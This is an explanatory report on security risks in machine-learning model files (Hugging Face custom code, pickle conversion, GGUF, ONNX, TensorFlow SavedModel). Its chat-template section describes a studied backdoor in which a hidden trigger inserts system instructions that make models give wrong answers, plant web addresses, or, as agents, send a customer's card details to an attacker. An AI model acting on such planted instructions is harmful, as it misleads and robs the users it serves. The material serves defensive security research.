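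Custom code has also become more common. People created fewer than 100 such repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers link that peak to the release of two families of language models, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. Llama 4 came out on 5 April and may well have contributed, but Qwen 3 came out on 29 April, too late to explain much of that month's total.

Siddiq and colleagues then traced which Python files could run during loading (67,009 of 128,487) and scanned them for security problems with several automatic tools. One tool, Semgrep, flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories (4.6%). About 65% of the weaknesses it classified there involved unsafe deserialization, mostly through pickle. A repository could therefore offer its weights in safetensors and still include Python code that opens a pickle file.

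Another tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the repositories, but most of its warnings concerned a common Python statement that rarely causes security problems. A search for known malware patterns found matches in 7%, over four fifths of them for a 3D-graphics file format. The researchers concluded that the matches were not clear evidence of malware. These results are mildly reassuring about the code on the hub at the time, but the tools detect careless coding and known patterns, so an attacker who writes tidy new code might evade them.

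The repository's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can replace a Python file after a user has checked it. Users can avoid loading the replacement by asking the library for one fixed version of the repository, known as a revision. In the roughly 600 developer discussions that the researchers read, some people believed that choosing a revision also turned on `trust_remote_code`. Others thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load metadata.

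Some developers refuse to use the setting, and some public model rankings forbid it. People who want the model anyway often copy the repository and edit the files by hand, or alter the library to get past the restriction. The model may then run, but they have to maintain a private copy, and its security is uncertain.

### When the library runs code without permission

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off helps only if the library enforces the setting. In July 2026 the security company Zafran Security disclosed three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating and similar models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that a specially made repository could silently run code on the user's machine, which the setting is meant to prevent. All three flaws were high-severity, and Diffusers is downloaded about seven million times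 a month.

These were bugs rather than features, because the code ran without the user's consent. They affected only some versions of the library and some ways of loading a model, which suggests that the permission check didn't cover every route, a gap like the one in PyTorch's restricted loader. A library may have many routes that import a Python file, and each one needs the check.

Choosing a repository with safetensors weights would not have protected users of the vulnerable versions. The attack depended on the repository and the library, so the remedy was to update the library or run it in a sandbox.

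### Converting pickle files

Many older models exist only as pickle files and have to be converted before others can use them as safetensors. A converter loads the old file, takes out the tensors and writes them to a new one. Loading the old file can run any code it contains, so conversion protects people who later use the new file but exposes whoever runs the converter.

The 2023 audit found this problem in Hugging Face's own conversion script, which loaded PyTorch files with unrestricted pickle. Dahlgren and colleagues proposed adding a warning in the short term, and later either using PyTorch's restricted loader or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved, although a warning doesn't remove the danger. Switching to the restricted loader would have reduced the danger but not eliminated it, because every version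 of that loader up to 2.5.1 later turned out to have a critical flaw.

Hugging Face also ran a converter as an online service, which put its own systems at risk. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), anyone can enter the address of any public repository, and the service converts the model and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or ignore. Since March 2023 these pull requests have come from a dedicated account, SFConvertBot.

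In February 2024 the AI security company HiddenLayer published research on how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's conversion service, which was meant to replace pickle files on the hub with safetensors. The service loaded models with PyTorch's ordinary loading function, so a malicious model submitted for conversion could run code inside it. An attacker who controlled the service could then tamper with the models that other people submitted. The altered models could have spread through the hub, because repository owners had good reason to trust proposals from Hugging Face's own tool.

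Casey and colleagues refer to a newer version of the tool that addressed HiddenLayer's findings. They suspect that its release explains a jump on 27 March 2024, when owners in their sample accepted 131 conversions, but they found no concrete evidence for this. A converter only needs to read one file and write another, so each conversion could run in its own sandbox, with no network connection and no stored passwords. This would contain most attacks of this kind, whatever the pickle file did.

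Owners also need to know whether the new file matches the old one. Casey and colleagues read 27 pull requests with comments from at least two people and found that checking the converted file was a main concern. Some developers reported corrupted files that crashed on loading or models that performed worse than before. In one case the converted file behaved like the original base model instead of the adapted version the owner had published. Hugging Face's developers confirmed in one discussion that the tool checks the model's results but not its hidden states, the intermediate values inside the calculation. These are reports from individual users, and the study didn't establish how often conversion goes wrong.

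Converting a model doesn't remove the old file either. In the same study, 394 repositories, or 98.7% of those the researchers checked, kept their PyTorch files after using the tool. Software that loads the old file instead of the safetensors version will still run pickle.

### Adoption and governance

Measuring how many models use safetensors is difficult. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than the format and that their owners had updated in 2024. Of the 4,889 recorded changes to model files, 418 added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those came from accepting a proposal from the conversion tool. PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common in this group in 2024. Because the sample excludes repositories created after the format's release, the results apply only to older models.

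The tool offered conversions to 35,094 repositories. When the researchers collected its pull requests, owners had accepted 13.9%, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Security may not be the main reason people switch to safetensors. One developer in the study said the point was less about precaution than about faster loading. Hugging Face also advertises the speed, and its documentation says the large language model BLOOM took ten minutes to load onto eight GPUs from ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds from safetensors. People who switch only for speed still get the safer format.

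Later studies differ widely in their findings. Kellas and colleagues found in 2025 that 21% of popular models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 6.6% of all models released with weights use safetensors.

The 6.6% figure is probably far too low. According to the same paper, safetensors became the default format in 2023. Hugging Face had about one million model repositories in August 2024 and the paper covers two million, so around half of its models appeared well after that change. Most of those models presumably use the default.

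Counts of every repository are also a poor guide to what people load, because most uploads attract almost no attention. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2.67 million public repositories. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 megabytes, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Studies of popular models therefore better reflect the risk that users face.

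On 8 April 2026, the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch, took over safetensors as one of its projects. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes two Hugging Face staff members, Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut, who hope for "a safe serialization format everywhere by default". Having both projects in the same foundation could help with that, because PyTorch's own saving function still produces pickle-based files.

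The announcement also overstates the benefit when it says that the move minimizes security risks associated with "model architectures and execution". A safetensors file contains no architecture, and most of the remaining risk lies in the code that supplies one.

Some of the popular new repositories in which Qin and colleagues found no pickle did not use safetensors either, because many publishers of language models prefer GGUF, which stores more than weights.

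## What does a GGUF file carry besides weights?

A GGUF file holds a language model's weights, settings and vocabulary, and usually its chat template, which is the only part that runs as a program. The template can take over the user's machine if the interpreter has no sandbox, and even in a safe interpreter it can add hidden instructions to the conversation.

GGUF comes from the developers of ggml, the numerical library that llama.cpp is built on. People mostly use it to share quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, across about 180,000 repositories. The companies that train models usually release them at full precision and leave the quantizing to volunteers, so many users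 get their file from someone other than the model's developer.

### The layout of a file

A GGUF file begins with a 24-byte header that contains the letters GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata comes next, then a table describing the tensors, then padding, then the weights.

Each metadata entry has a name, a type and a value. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, a value can be a number, true or false, text, or an array of values. None of these types is a function or a class, so a GGUF file can't make the loader import and call Python code, as a pickle file can. Some names are standard. `general.architecture` identifies the model's design, other entries give the number of layers or list the vocabulary, and `tokenizer.chat_template` holds the chat template. Anyone can add their own entries.

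NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* points out that a repository with safetensors weights spreads much the same material over several JSON files. The convenience of a single file is a large part of GGUF's appeal.

The file names the model's architecture but doesn't define it. If it names `llama`, the loader uses its own built-in code for that architecture. A possible future extension mentioned in the specification would store a computation graph in the file, so that a loader could run architectures it has no code for. Such a file would control the model's calculation, which a GGUF file can't do today.

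### Where the model ends

Suppose a GGUF file holds the 2-by-2 tensor "test" from the safetensors example and a second tensor, "bias", with two 32-bit numbers. Its only metadata entry gives the architecture as `llama`. A piece of text takes up eight bytes for its length plus one byte for each of these plain characters, and the whole file looks like this:

| Bytes | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | Header | 24 |
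| 24–68 | Metadata entry for the architecture | 45 |
| 69–112 | Table entry for "test" | 44 |
| 113–148 | Table entry for "bias" | 36 |
| 149–159 | Padding | 11 |
| 160–175 | The four numbers of "test" | 16 |
| 176–191 | Padding | 16 |
| 192–199 | The two numbers of "bias" | 8 |

The weights have to start at a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 unless the metadata gives another value. If the tensor table ends after p bytes and the alignment is A, then

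start = p + (A − (p mod A)) mod A

Here p is 149, and 149 mod 32 is 21, so the file needs 11 bytes of padding and the weights start at byte 160. The table gives each tensor's offset from that point, which is 0 for "test" and 32 for "bias". The model's data ends where the farthest tensor ends:

end = start + the largest value of (offset + size)

In the example this is 160 + 32 + 8 = 200.

A GGUF file can carry data that doesn't belong to the model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that its tables point to. If those parts take up 200 bytes of a 5,000-byte file, the programs ignore the other 4,800 bytes without a warning. An attacker can therefore append a complete program to a model, and the model will load and behave as before. The safetensors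 loader would reject a file with data appended this way.

The extra bytes run only if someone copies them out of the file and executes them, which the attackers behind the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 tried to get users to do. A check can find such bytes by subtracting the calculated end from the file's size. It should allow up to 31 zero bytes at the default alignment, because the software that writes the file may pad the last tensor too.

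### Bugs in the parsers

A GGUF loader reads many numbers from the file, including text lengths, counts, shapes and offsets. Using any of them unchecked can cause the same kind of memory error as in PyTorch's restricted loader. llama.cpp is a C++ project, and C++ doesn't prevent such errors the way Rust mostly does for safetensors.

*GGUF Format*, a guide for people who test parsers with malformed files, lists several heap overflows that Cisco's security group Talos found in llama.cpp, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. A heap overflow writes past the end of a block of memory. More recently, a researcher published *llama.cpp GGUF loader*, a set of malformed files that make the loader access memory out of bounds and crash. One of them, only 288 bytes long, works because the loader put no limit on a count in the metadata. The published files only crash the program, but a skilled attacker can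 sometimes do more with this kind of bug.

Recent versions of the loader reject duplicate names and tensor shapes whose element count would overflow an integer. Fixes for the remaining bugs may reach users slowly, because many other programs that run models include a copy of llama.cpp's code, and each must update its copy.

### What the chat template does

A language model has no built-in way to tell who is speaking, so its developers train it on conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers around each message. It performs worse if the layout is wrong. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use different markers, but each GGUF file includes a template for its model's layout, so one program can run them all.

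The inference engine, the program that runs the model, applies the template each time it generates a reply. It gives the template the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role (system, user or assistant). A system message contains standing instructions, usually from whoever set up the service. Developers train models to give system messages more authority than user messages.

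Jinja has conditions, loops, reusable blocks called macros, and functions for searching, cutting and joining text. Templates need these features, for example to describe the tools a model may use, turn its reasoning mode on or off, or handle images. A harmless template can therefore be hundreds of lines long and full of conditions. Unlike a pickle file, a properly confined template has loops and conditions but can't call arbitrary Python functions.

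Take a user who asks for the capital of France, learns that it is Paris, and then asks how many people live there. A simple, harmless template processes these three messages as follows:

1. It writes the marker that begins every text for this model.
2. It checks whether the first message is a system message. There isn't one, so it continues.
3. It sees that the first message comes from the user. It writes a marker that opens the user's turn, copies the question, and writes a marker that closes the turn.
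4. It does the same for the model's answer, with the marker for the assistant.
5. It adds the second question in the same way as the first.
6. The list is now finished. Since the engine wants a reply, the template writes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and stops.

The model continues the text from there, and that continuation is its answer to the second question. When the user writes again, the engine reruns the template, now on five messages.

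A template can add text that neither the user nor the model wrote. At step 2, it could insert its own system message, and harmless templates sometimes do, typically with a line calling the model a helpful assistant. A condition can also check a message's content, not just who wrote it. These two abilities allow a template to contain hidden logic.

Models in the safetensors and PyTorch formats use the same kind of template. Düzgün notes that it is usually in a separate file, `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. Someone who chooses safetensors weights to avoid hostile code still runs the template, though a separate text file is easier to inspect than an entry inside several gigabytes of binary data.

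### When a template can run host code

Jinja is a Python library, and its ordinary version lets a template access the internals of the Python objects it receives. A malicious template can use that access to reach functions that control the operating system. Jinja also has a sandboxed version that blocks this, but the inference engine's developers have to choose it.

A GGUF file's metadata can include a chat template, and llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, originally ran some of these templates without a sandbox. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), the package first tried to match the template to a format it knew. If it found no match, it ran the file's own template each time the user chatted with the model. A malicious GGUF file could therefore run any code on the user's machine during inference, rather than at load time. The database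 rates the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, at 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, and version 0.2.72 fixed it in May 2024.

Almost two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, a framework for serving language models to many users at once. On 20 April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published an advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-5760. When SGLang's reranking endpoint received a request to sort documents by relevance to a query, it ran the loaded model's chat template in ordinary Jinja. A malicious GGUF file could therefore run Python code on the server, which an attacker could use to steal data or reach other machines on the network.

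Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists every SGLang version before 0.5.11 as affected. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the US agency CISA noted on the day of publication that a demonstration of the attack existed, but recorded no real attacks. CERT/CC recommended replacing Jinja's ordinary environment with its immutable sandbox, a small code change. SGLang's maintainers didn't respond while CERT/CC was coordinating the disclosure, although Wiz's list implies that they fixed the flaw in version 0.5.11.

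Both flaws were in the software that ran the template, and the GGUF format itself worked as intended. In llama.cpp, the same malicious file could not have reached the operating system, because C++ programs run templates in their own restricted interpreters. Düzgün points out that these interpreters have no underlying Python for a template to reach. A user can't tell from the file alone whether its template can reach the operating system, because that depends on the engine and, in SGLang's case, also on the kind of request.

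### When a template changes what the model reads

A confined template can only produce text, but the model acts on that text. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues, from Fujitsu and the security company Pillar Security, measured what an attacker can achieve through that text. The first version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

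Without changing the weights, the researchers altered templates to add a system instruction when the user's latest message contains a chosen trigger phrase. If the trigger is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. They tested 18 open models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using both the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger.

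In one experiment the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, with 500 questions per condition. In another it asked the model to include a particular web address in its reply, either visibly, hidden in the page's formatting code, or in encoded form. The averages were:

| Measure | Original template, no trigger | Altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
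| Replies with the address, visible | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with the address, hidden | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with the address, encoded | 0% | 67% |

*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026), which summarizes the first version of the paper, gives a success rate above 90% for the planted addresses. In the revised paper, only the visible addresses come close to that rate.

The attack's effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, but only from 90.0% to 67.6% for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3. Within the Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, every larger model gave fewer correct answers under attack than the smaller ones. This fits the researchers' explanation that the attack relies on a model's ability to follow instructions, and so works better on more capable models. They found a correlation and say they haven't established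 the cause.

Accuracy changed by an average of only 1.7 percentage points when the researchers used the trigger without the altered template, or the altered template without the trigger. Adding the trigger phrase to the questions probably caused these changes, because without it both templates give the model identical text, and the researchers chose settings under which a model gives the same answer to the same text. Testing a model's quality therefore won't reveal an altered template unless a test question happens to contain the trigger.

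The choice of inference engine made little difference either. The researchers repeated the tests with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates stayed within 5% of llama.cpp's on average. This is also expected, because all four engines run the template from the file and pass the resulting text to the model.

An altered template can do more damage when the model works as an agent, using tools to act on the user's behalf. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, the trigger led Mistral-8B to carry out the attacker's action in 61% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Without the trigger, no model did so in more than 0.8% of cases. Qwen3-8B's rate with the trigger was only 19%, but the researchers don't attribute this to resistance. In most of the failed attacks, its reasoning covered only the user's task or reached the length limit before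 finishing.

They also built a mock online shop and had a web-browsing agent buy two items there. In all four runs with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's made-up card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In three runs without the trigger, the server received nothing.

The defences that come with these benchmarks helped little, because they were designed to stop hostile instructions in e-mails, web pages and tool descriptions. Text from the template arrives as a system message, which the agent is supposed to trust. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, one defence lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but with it on, the agent failed every legitimate task.

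Developers train models to follow system messages, so anyone who controls the system message could make a model give wrong answers. The experiments show that a stranger can get that control by uploading a file, without access to the computer that runs the model and without the skill or money needed to retrain it.

### Defences against altered templates

A sandbox doesn't help against this second risk, because the template uses only operations that Jinja allows. But a template is plain text that behaves the same way every time, so it is far easier to check than weights are.

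Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's developer published, and they released a tool that shows the differences line by line. This works well if the two should be identical, but many organisations legitimately adapt templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, and a comparison flags those changes too. Some users could avoid running the embedded template, because llama.cpp's server accepts a template from a separate file, which could be the developer's original.

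Model hubs could also scan for templates that loop through the messages, check the user's words for a particular phrase and then insert a system instruction. Each step has harmless uses, but the combination is unusual. The researchers say that such a scanner would have caught the altered files in their evaluation, but concede that an attacker who expects it could disguise the logic. Fogel also proposes that model developers sign their templates cryptographically. A signature would help only if users know whose signature to expect, and it would have to survive quantization by volunteers.

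Neither of the two companies the researchers contacted promised a change. In June 2025 Hugging Face concluded that the behaviour wasn't a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. That is a lot to expect, because most users don't know that the file contains a template.

The researchers also wrote defensive templates that remove fake role markers from the user's message and label the rest as untrusted. Together with a safety-oriented system message, these raised the rate at which models refused malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, and the models still answered every harmless question in the test. Such a template protects the operator of a service from hostile users, but not from whoever wrote the template.

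### What the templates in public files look like

The experiments can't show how often people tamper with templates. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson looked for evidence on behalf of Splunk, a data analysis software company. Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026. Since the metadata is at the front of each file, the survey program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes. It collected metadata from roughly 156,000 files. After removing duplicates and other noise, Hodgkinson had about 1,200 distinct records, and from those, about 50 unique templates.

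None of the 50 looked malicious. Hodgkinson paid particular attention to files whose embedded template differed from the one shown in the repository, especially if the embedded one added instructions. Some templates did differ, but only in style or structure, usually because someone had adapted them to different software. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the template but only weak evidence that something is wrong with it.

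The survey is reassuring but probably less complete than it sounds. Fogel reports around 2,600 distinct templates on Hugging Face in the same month, and the revised paper counts 3,130 in April. The gap is most likely because Hodgkinson's clean-up merged templates with small differences. An altered template may differ from the original by fewer than ten lines out of several hundred, so a clean-up that ignored differences of that size could have hidden one.

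Coverage is another problem. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF repositories hold about ten files on average, often the same model at different levels of precision. If Splunk's 156,000 files came from nearly as many repositories, the survey left most files unread, and an attacker needs to alter only one. The program also stopped reading long before the end of any large file, so it couldn't have detected bytes after the last tensor. Tampering was probably rare in January 2026, but files with malicious templates had reached the hub by November.

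## What can the graph in an ONNX file compute?

The graph in an ONNX file can describe essentially any calculation, including ones with conditions and loops. Its standard operators only turn tensors into other tensors, so they can't open files, use the network or start programs. An ONNX model can still access the user's machine through custom operators from a separately installed library, or through weights stored in other files. TensorFlow's SavedModel format holds a similar graph, but TensorFlow's operators can read and write files and use the network, so a malicious SavedModel can do far more damage.

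ONNX stands for Open Neural Network Exchange. The program that runs an ONNX model is called a runtime. Some runtimes run the graph one operation at a time, while others, such as NVIDIA's TensorRT, first translate it into code for a particular processor.

### What the file stores

An ONNX file uses Protocol Buffers, a compact binary encoding for structured data. According to ONNX's specification, the file contains a main graph, the version numbers the graph depends on, and optional descriptive text.

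The graph lists its inputs, outputs, constants and nodes. The constants, which ONNX calls initializers, are mostly the model's weights. Each node applies one operator and specifies the operator's name, inputs, outputs and any fixed settings, which ONNX calls attributes.

Names connect the nodes. If one node produces a value named `total` and another reads `total`, the runtime passes the first node's result to the second. Every output needs a unique name, and each node has to come after the nodes it depends on, so a graph can't contain a cycle.

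Each file also records which version of the operator set it uses, so that an old model keeps its meaning when operators change. ONNX's introduction to the format gives the example of Add, which changed in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14. The runtime uses the newest definition that is no newer than the version in the file, so a file with version 15 gets the Add of version 14, and a file with version 12 gets the Add of version 7. ONNX's *API Reference* gives 28 as the current version of the set.

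The standard operators belong to two groups, or domains. The main one covers matrix arithmetic, comparisons, image processing and the usual layers of a neural network. The other covers older methods such as decision trees. A file can also define functions, which are new operators built from existing ones. A function saves repetition but can't do anything its component operators can't.

An attribute can be a number, a piece of text, a tensor or a graph. ONNX builds its conditionals and loops from these nested graphs, called subgraphs.

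### A condition, worked through

ONNX's operator for conditions is *If*, which has one subgraph for when the condition is true and another for when it is false. The two subgraphs must have the same number of outputs.

Take a graph with one input, x, which is a list of numbers, and two constants, 0 and 1. It computes

y = x + 1, if the numbers in x add up to more than 0

y = x − 1, otherwise

The main graph needs three nodes:

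| Node | Operator | Reads | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReduceSum | x | total |
| 2 | Greater | total, 0 | positive |
| 3 | If | positive | y |

One of the If node's two subgraphs has a single Add node, which adds 1 to every number in x, and the other has a single Sub node, which subtracts 1. Neither subgraph has to list x as an input, because a subgraph can read values from the graph around it.

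For x = (2, 3, −1), the total is 4, so the runtime adds 1 to each element and y = (3, 4, 0). For x = (2, −5, 1), the total is −2, so it subtracts 1 from each element and y = (1, −6, 0).

A graph can make the same choice without If by computing both x + 1 and x − 1 and then selecting one with the Where operator. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a graph without If treats all its inputs alike. An attacker can use this ability to hide a trigger in the graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks of this kind.

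### Loops

ONNX has two operators for repetition. Scan runs a subgraph once for each row of its input, so the size of the input fixes the number of iterations. Loop is more general. ONNX's *Loop* gives it an optional limit on the number of iterations and an optional condition for continuing:

| Limit | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The subgraph runs that many times |
| No | Yes | It runs until the condition is false |
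| Yes | Yes | It runs until either one stops it |
| No | No | It never stops |

This is consistent with the rule against cycles because the subgraph itself has none. The runtime runs the subgraph repeatedly, passing the results of each iteration to the next.

ONNX's documentation includes an example loop with a = 3, b = 6 and a limit of ten iterations. Each iteration replaces b with a − b, and the loop continues if the sum of a and the old b is greater than the new b. In the first iteration, the new b is 3 − 6 = −3 and the sum is 3 + 6 = 9, so the loop continues. In the second, the new b is 3 − (−3) = 6 and the sum is 3 + (−3) = 0, so the loop stops before reaching its limit.

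### How expressive such graphs are

A graph built from standard operators always finishes if it doesn't use Loop, because each node runs at most once, or a limited number of times inside a Scan. A Loop with an iteration limit also finishes. A Loop with only a condition may run forever, and whether it does can depend on the input.

Loop also makes ONNX a general programming language. *CHIP-8 in ONNX*, a project on Hugging Face, calls the operator set "Turing-complete in any reasonable sense of the phrase". A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. The project supports the claim with a working program but gives no formal proof.

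The program emulates CHIP-8, a very simple computer design from 1977, using only standard ONNX operators. Three tensors hold the emulated machine's memory, registers and screen. A Loop operator passes them from one iteration to the next, and its subgraph of about 600 nodes executes one CHIP-8 instruction per iteration. The file is about 40 kilobytes and has no trained weights. The program runs about 2,500 CHIP-8 instructions a second on a laptop.

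Strict Turing completeness requires unlimited memory, and the imitated machine has only four kilobytes. But a Loop can also pass a sequence of tensors from one iteration to the next, and that sequence can grow. The specification therefore doesn't seem to set a fixed limit on memory, and the claim is very likely true in the strict sense as well.

*Doom on ONNX* is a larger demonstration. Its 8.4-megabyte file contains a simulated processor and the 1993 video game Doom, again without custom operators. Running 80 million instructions took 10.8 hours, or about nine minutes per frame.

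Both projects also show how isolated a graph is. The CHIP-8 graph can't read the keyboard, so the program that calls it has to supply the key presses as a tensor. The Doom graph can't read the clock, so the calling program writes the time into its memory. Neither can draw on the real screen, so each returns a tensor that ordinary Python code turns into a picture.

If the operator set is Turing-complete, no scanner can determine for every graph whether it will finish or what it will output. A scanner can still easily list the operators in a graph, and those operators strictly limit what the graph can access. For security, this limit matters more than what the graph can compute, because a graph without file access can't be used to steal files, whatever it computes.

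### What standard operators cannot do

The ONNX specification defines a graph as a computation without side effects, meaning it produces its outputs and changes nothing else. The same input should give the same output unless the graph uses random numbers. No standard operator opens an arbitrary file, connects to a network or starts a program.

A hostile graph can still waste resources. A small file with an endless loop can occupy a processor until someone stops it, and a graph can also require more memory than the machine has. A service that runs other people's models needs its own limits on time and memory.

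ONNX (2026), the security assurance case for the project's core library, sets out which threats the library should withstand. It says the library doesn't use the network or run system commands, and should read untrusted files without corrupting memory. These claims cover only the library, which reads, checks and converts ONNX files, and not the separate runtimes that most people use to run them. A runtime with a memory bug could be open to the same kind of attack as llama.cpp.

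The core ONNX library includes a small runtime that shows how each operator should behave. The ONNX project's maintainers don't yet consider this runtime safe for untrusted models.

Loading a file doesn't check it against the specification either. The user has to run a separate checker, and even a model that passes may contain nodes that violate the specification. The parser also keeps any fields it doesn't recognise, so that older software can read newer files. An ONNX file can therefore carry data unrelated to the model, as a GGUF file can.

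### Custom operators

No standard set can include every operation researchers invent, and some operations run much faster as dedicated code. For example, a graph can calculate distances between many pairs of points with Scan, but ONNX's introduction reports that a custom operator is significantly faster.

An ONNX file can use a custom operator by giving its name and domain, but the file doesn't contain the operator's code. ONNX's versioning rules leave it to each runtime to connect the name to an implementation. The implementation usually comes from a library the user has installed. If the runtime doesn't support the operator, the specification requires it to reject the model.

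The installed library is ordinary host code, so an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model with instructions to install a hostile library first. The danger resembles that of `trust_remote_code`, but installing a library is a more deliberate step than switching on a setting. An attacker could also exploit a well-meant library if one of its operators reads files or contains a memory bug, because the model's author chooses that operator's inputs.

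Users can check for custom operators before running a model because every file lists the domains it uses. If a file lists only the two standard domains, custom operators are less likely but still possible, because ONNX also lets developers add their own operators under a standard domain. A thorough check therefore compares every operator's name with the official list.

### Weights in other files

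Many models are larger than two gigabytes, the maximum size of a Protocol Buffers message, so ONNX allows a tensor's numbers to be stored in a separate file. ONNX's *External Data* explains that the tensor then includes the file's path, relative to the folder that contains the model, and optionally the position where its numbers begin. The path must not lead up into a parent folder.

The model's author writes this path, and the loader opens whatever file it points to. If the loader doesn't confine the path to the model's folder, it may read a private document and treat the bytes as weights. The documentation of rten, another ONNX runtime, warns that such data may appear in the model's results.

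Reading files may do little harm by itself on a personal computer, because the graph cannot send their contents to anyone. The risk is much greater for an online service that runs models from strangers and returns the output, because an attacker could submit a model that outputs the server's files.

ONNX's core library has had several flaws of this kind. HiddenLayer's *Path sanitization bypass leading to arbitrary read* (2024) reported one in which the library failed to sanitize the path properly.

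The flaws published in 2026 involve links in the file system. A symbolic link redirects to another file, so a path that appears to stay inside the model's folder can lead outside it. The vulnerability database OSV lists two flaws of this type, *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) and *CVE-2026-34447* (2026). A hard link is a second name for the same file and looks like any other file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026), the library checked for symbolic links but missed hard links.

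OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026) concerns saving a model rather than loading one. An attacker who could already write to the folder where a victim saved weights could put a symbolic link there, and the library would follow the link and add data to another of the victim's files.

| Published | Flaw | Possible harm | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Faulty path cleaning | Reading files | 1.4.0 to 1.15.0 |
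| April 2026 | Symbolic links, CVE-2026-27489 | Reading files | Before 1.21.0 |
| April 2026 | Symbolic links, CVE-2026-34447 | Reading files | Before 1.21.0 |
| April 2026 | Hard links, CVE-2026-34446 | Reading files | Before 1.21.0 |
| August 2026 | Symbolic links, CVE-2026-49114 | Writing files | Before 1.21.0 |

The severity scores are a poor guide to how much these flaws matter. CVE-2026-27489 scores 8.7 out of 10 and CVE-2026-34447 scores 5.5, although their descriptions are nearly identical. The scores were calculated with different versions of the scoring system and different assumptions about the attack. The 8.7 is for an attacker who works over a network without the user's help, as in the online service above, and the 5.5 is for one who needs the user to open the model on their own machine.

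The library now has four layers of checks. ONNX's *External Data Security* says reading goes through all four, including checks before and after the library opens the file. The library checks again after opening because someone might swap the file in between. It also refuses any file with more than one hard link. Writing goes through only two layers, since the file may not exist yet.

These fixes protect only programs that use ONNX's own code to open the files. rten accepts only file names with certain endings and no folders, which is stricter than the specification. Another runtime could follow the specification's wording and still fail to check for links. A model file that is harmless in one runtime may therefore be able to read private files in another.

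### TensorFlow's operators can reach the host

According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300*, SavedModel remains TensorFlow's universal format, although Keras 3 has replaced it with `.keras` files.

TensorFlow's developers designed its graphs to run whole training systems, so a saved graph can contain operators that read data, save training progress and exchange results between machines. TensorFlow's policy warns about untrusted models in general. It also states that there are no good ways to detect malicious models, and recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox.

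Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that survive when someone saves a model, and used language models to sort them into five main capabilities. The total probably includes the ordinary arithmetic that every model needs, so it isn't a count of dangerous functions. But 20 of the functions were enough to build four attacks, which between them could leak files, reveal the user's IP address, run arbitrary code and give the attacker a command line on the machine. The scanners the researchers tried missed all four attacks.

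Digregorio and colleagues later tested their detection system, which looks for unexpected effects on the host, on four examples of this attack. It flagged all four, which is good independent evidence that the attacks work.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI*, did similar work on version 2.18.0 for the security company Palo Alto Networks. They built an AI agent that read TensorFlow's source code and looked for functions that end up in saved models and can read a file, write a file, send data or receive data. They were most interested in functions with some other official purpose, such as debugging or printing. Their paper lists seven examples that they checked by hand:

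| Ability | Examples listed |
|---|---|
| Read a file | 2 |
| Write a file | 2 |
| Send data over a network | 2 |
| Receive data over a network | 1 |

They don't report a total, so the table can't show how common such functions are.

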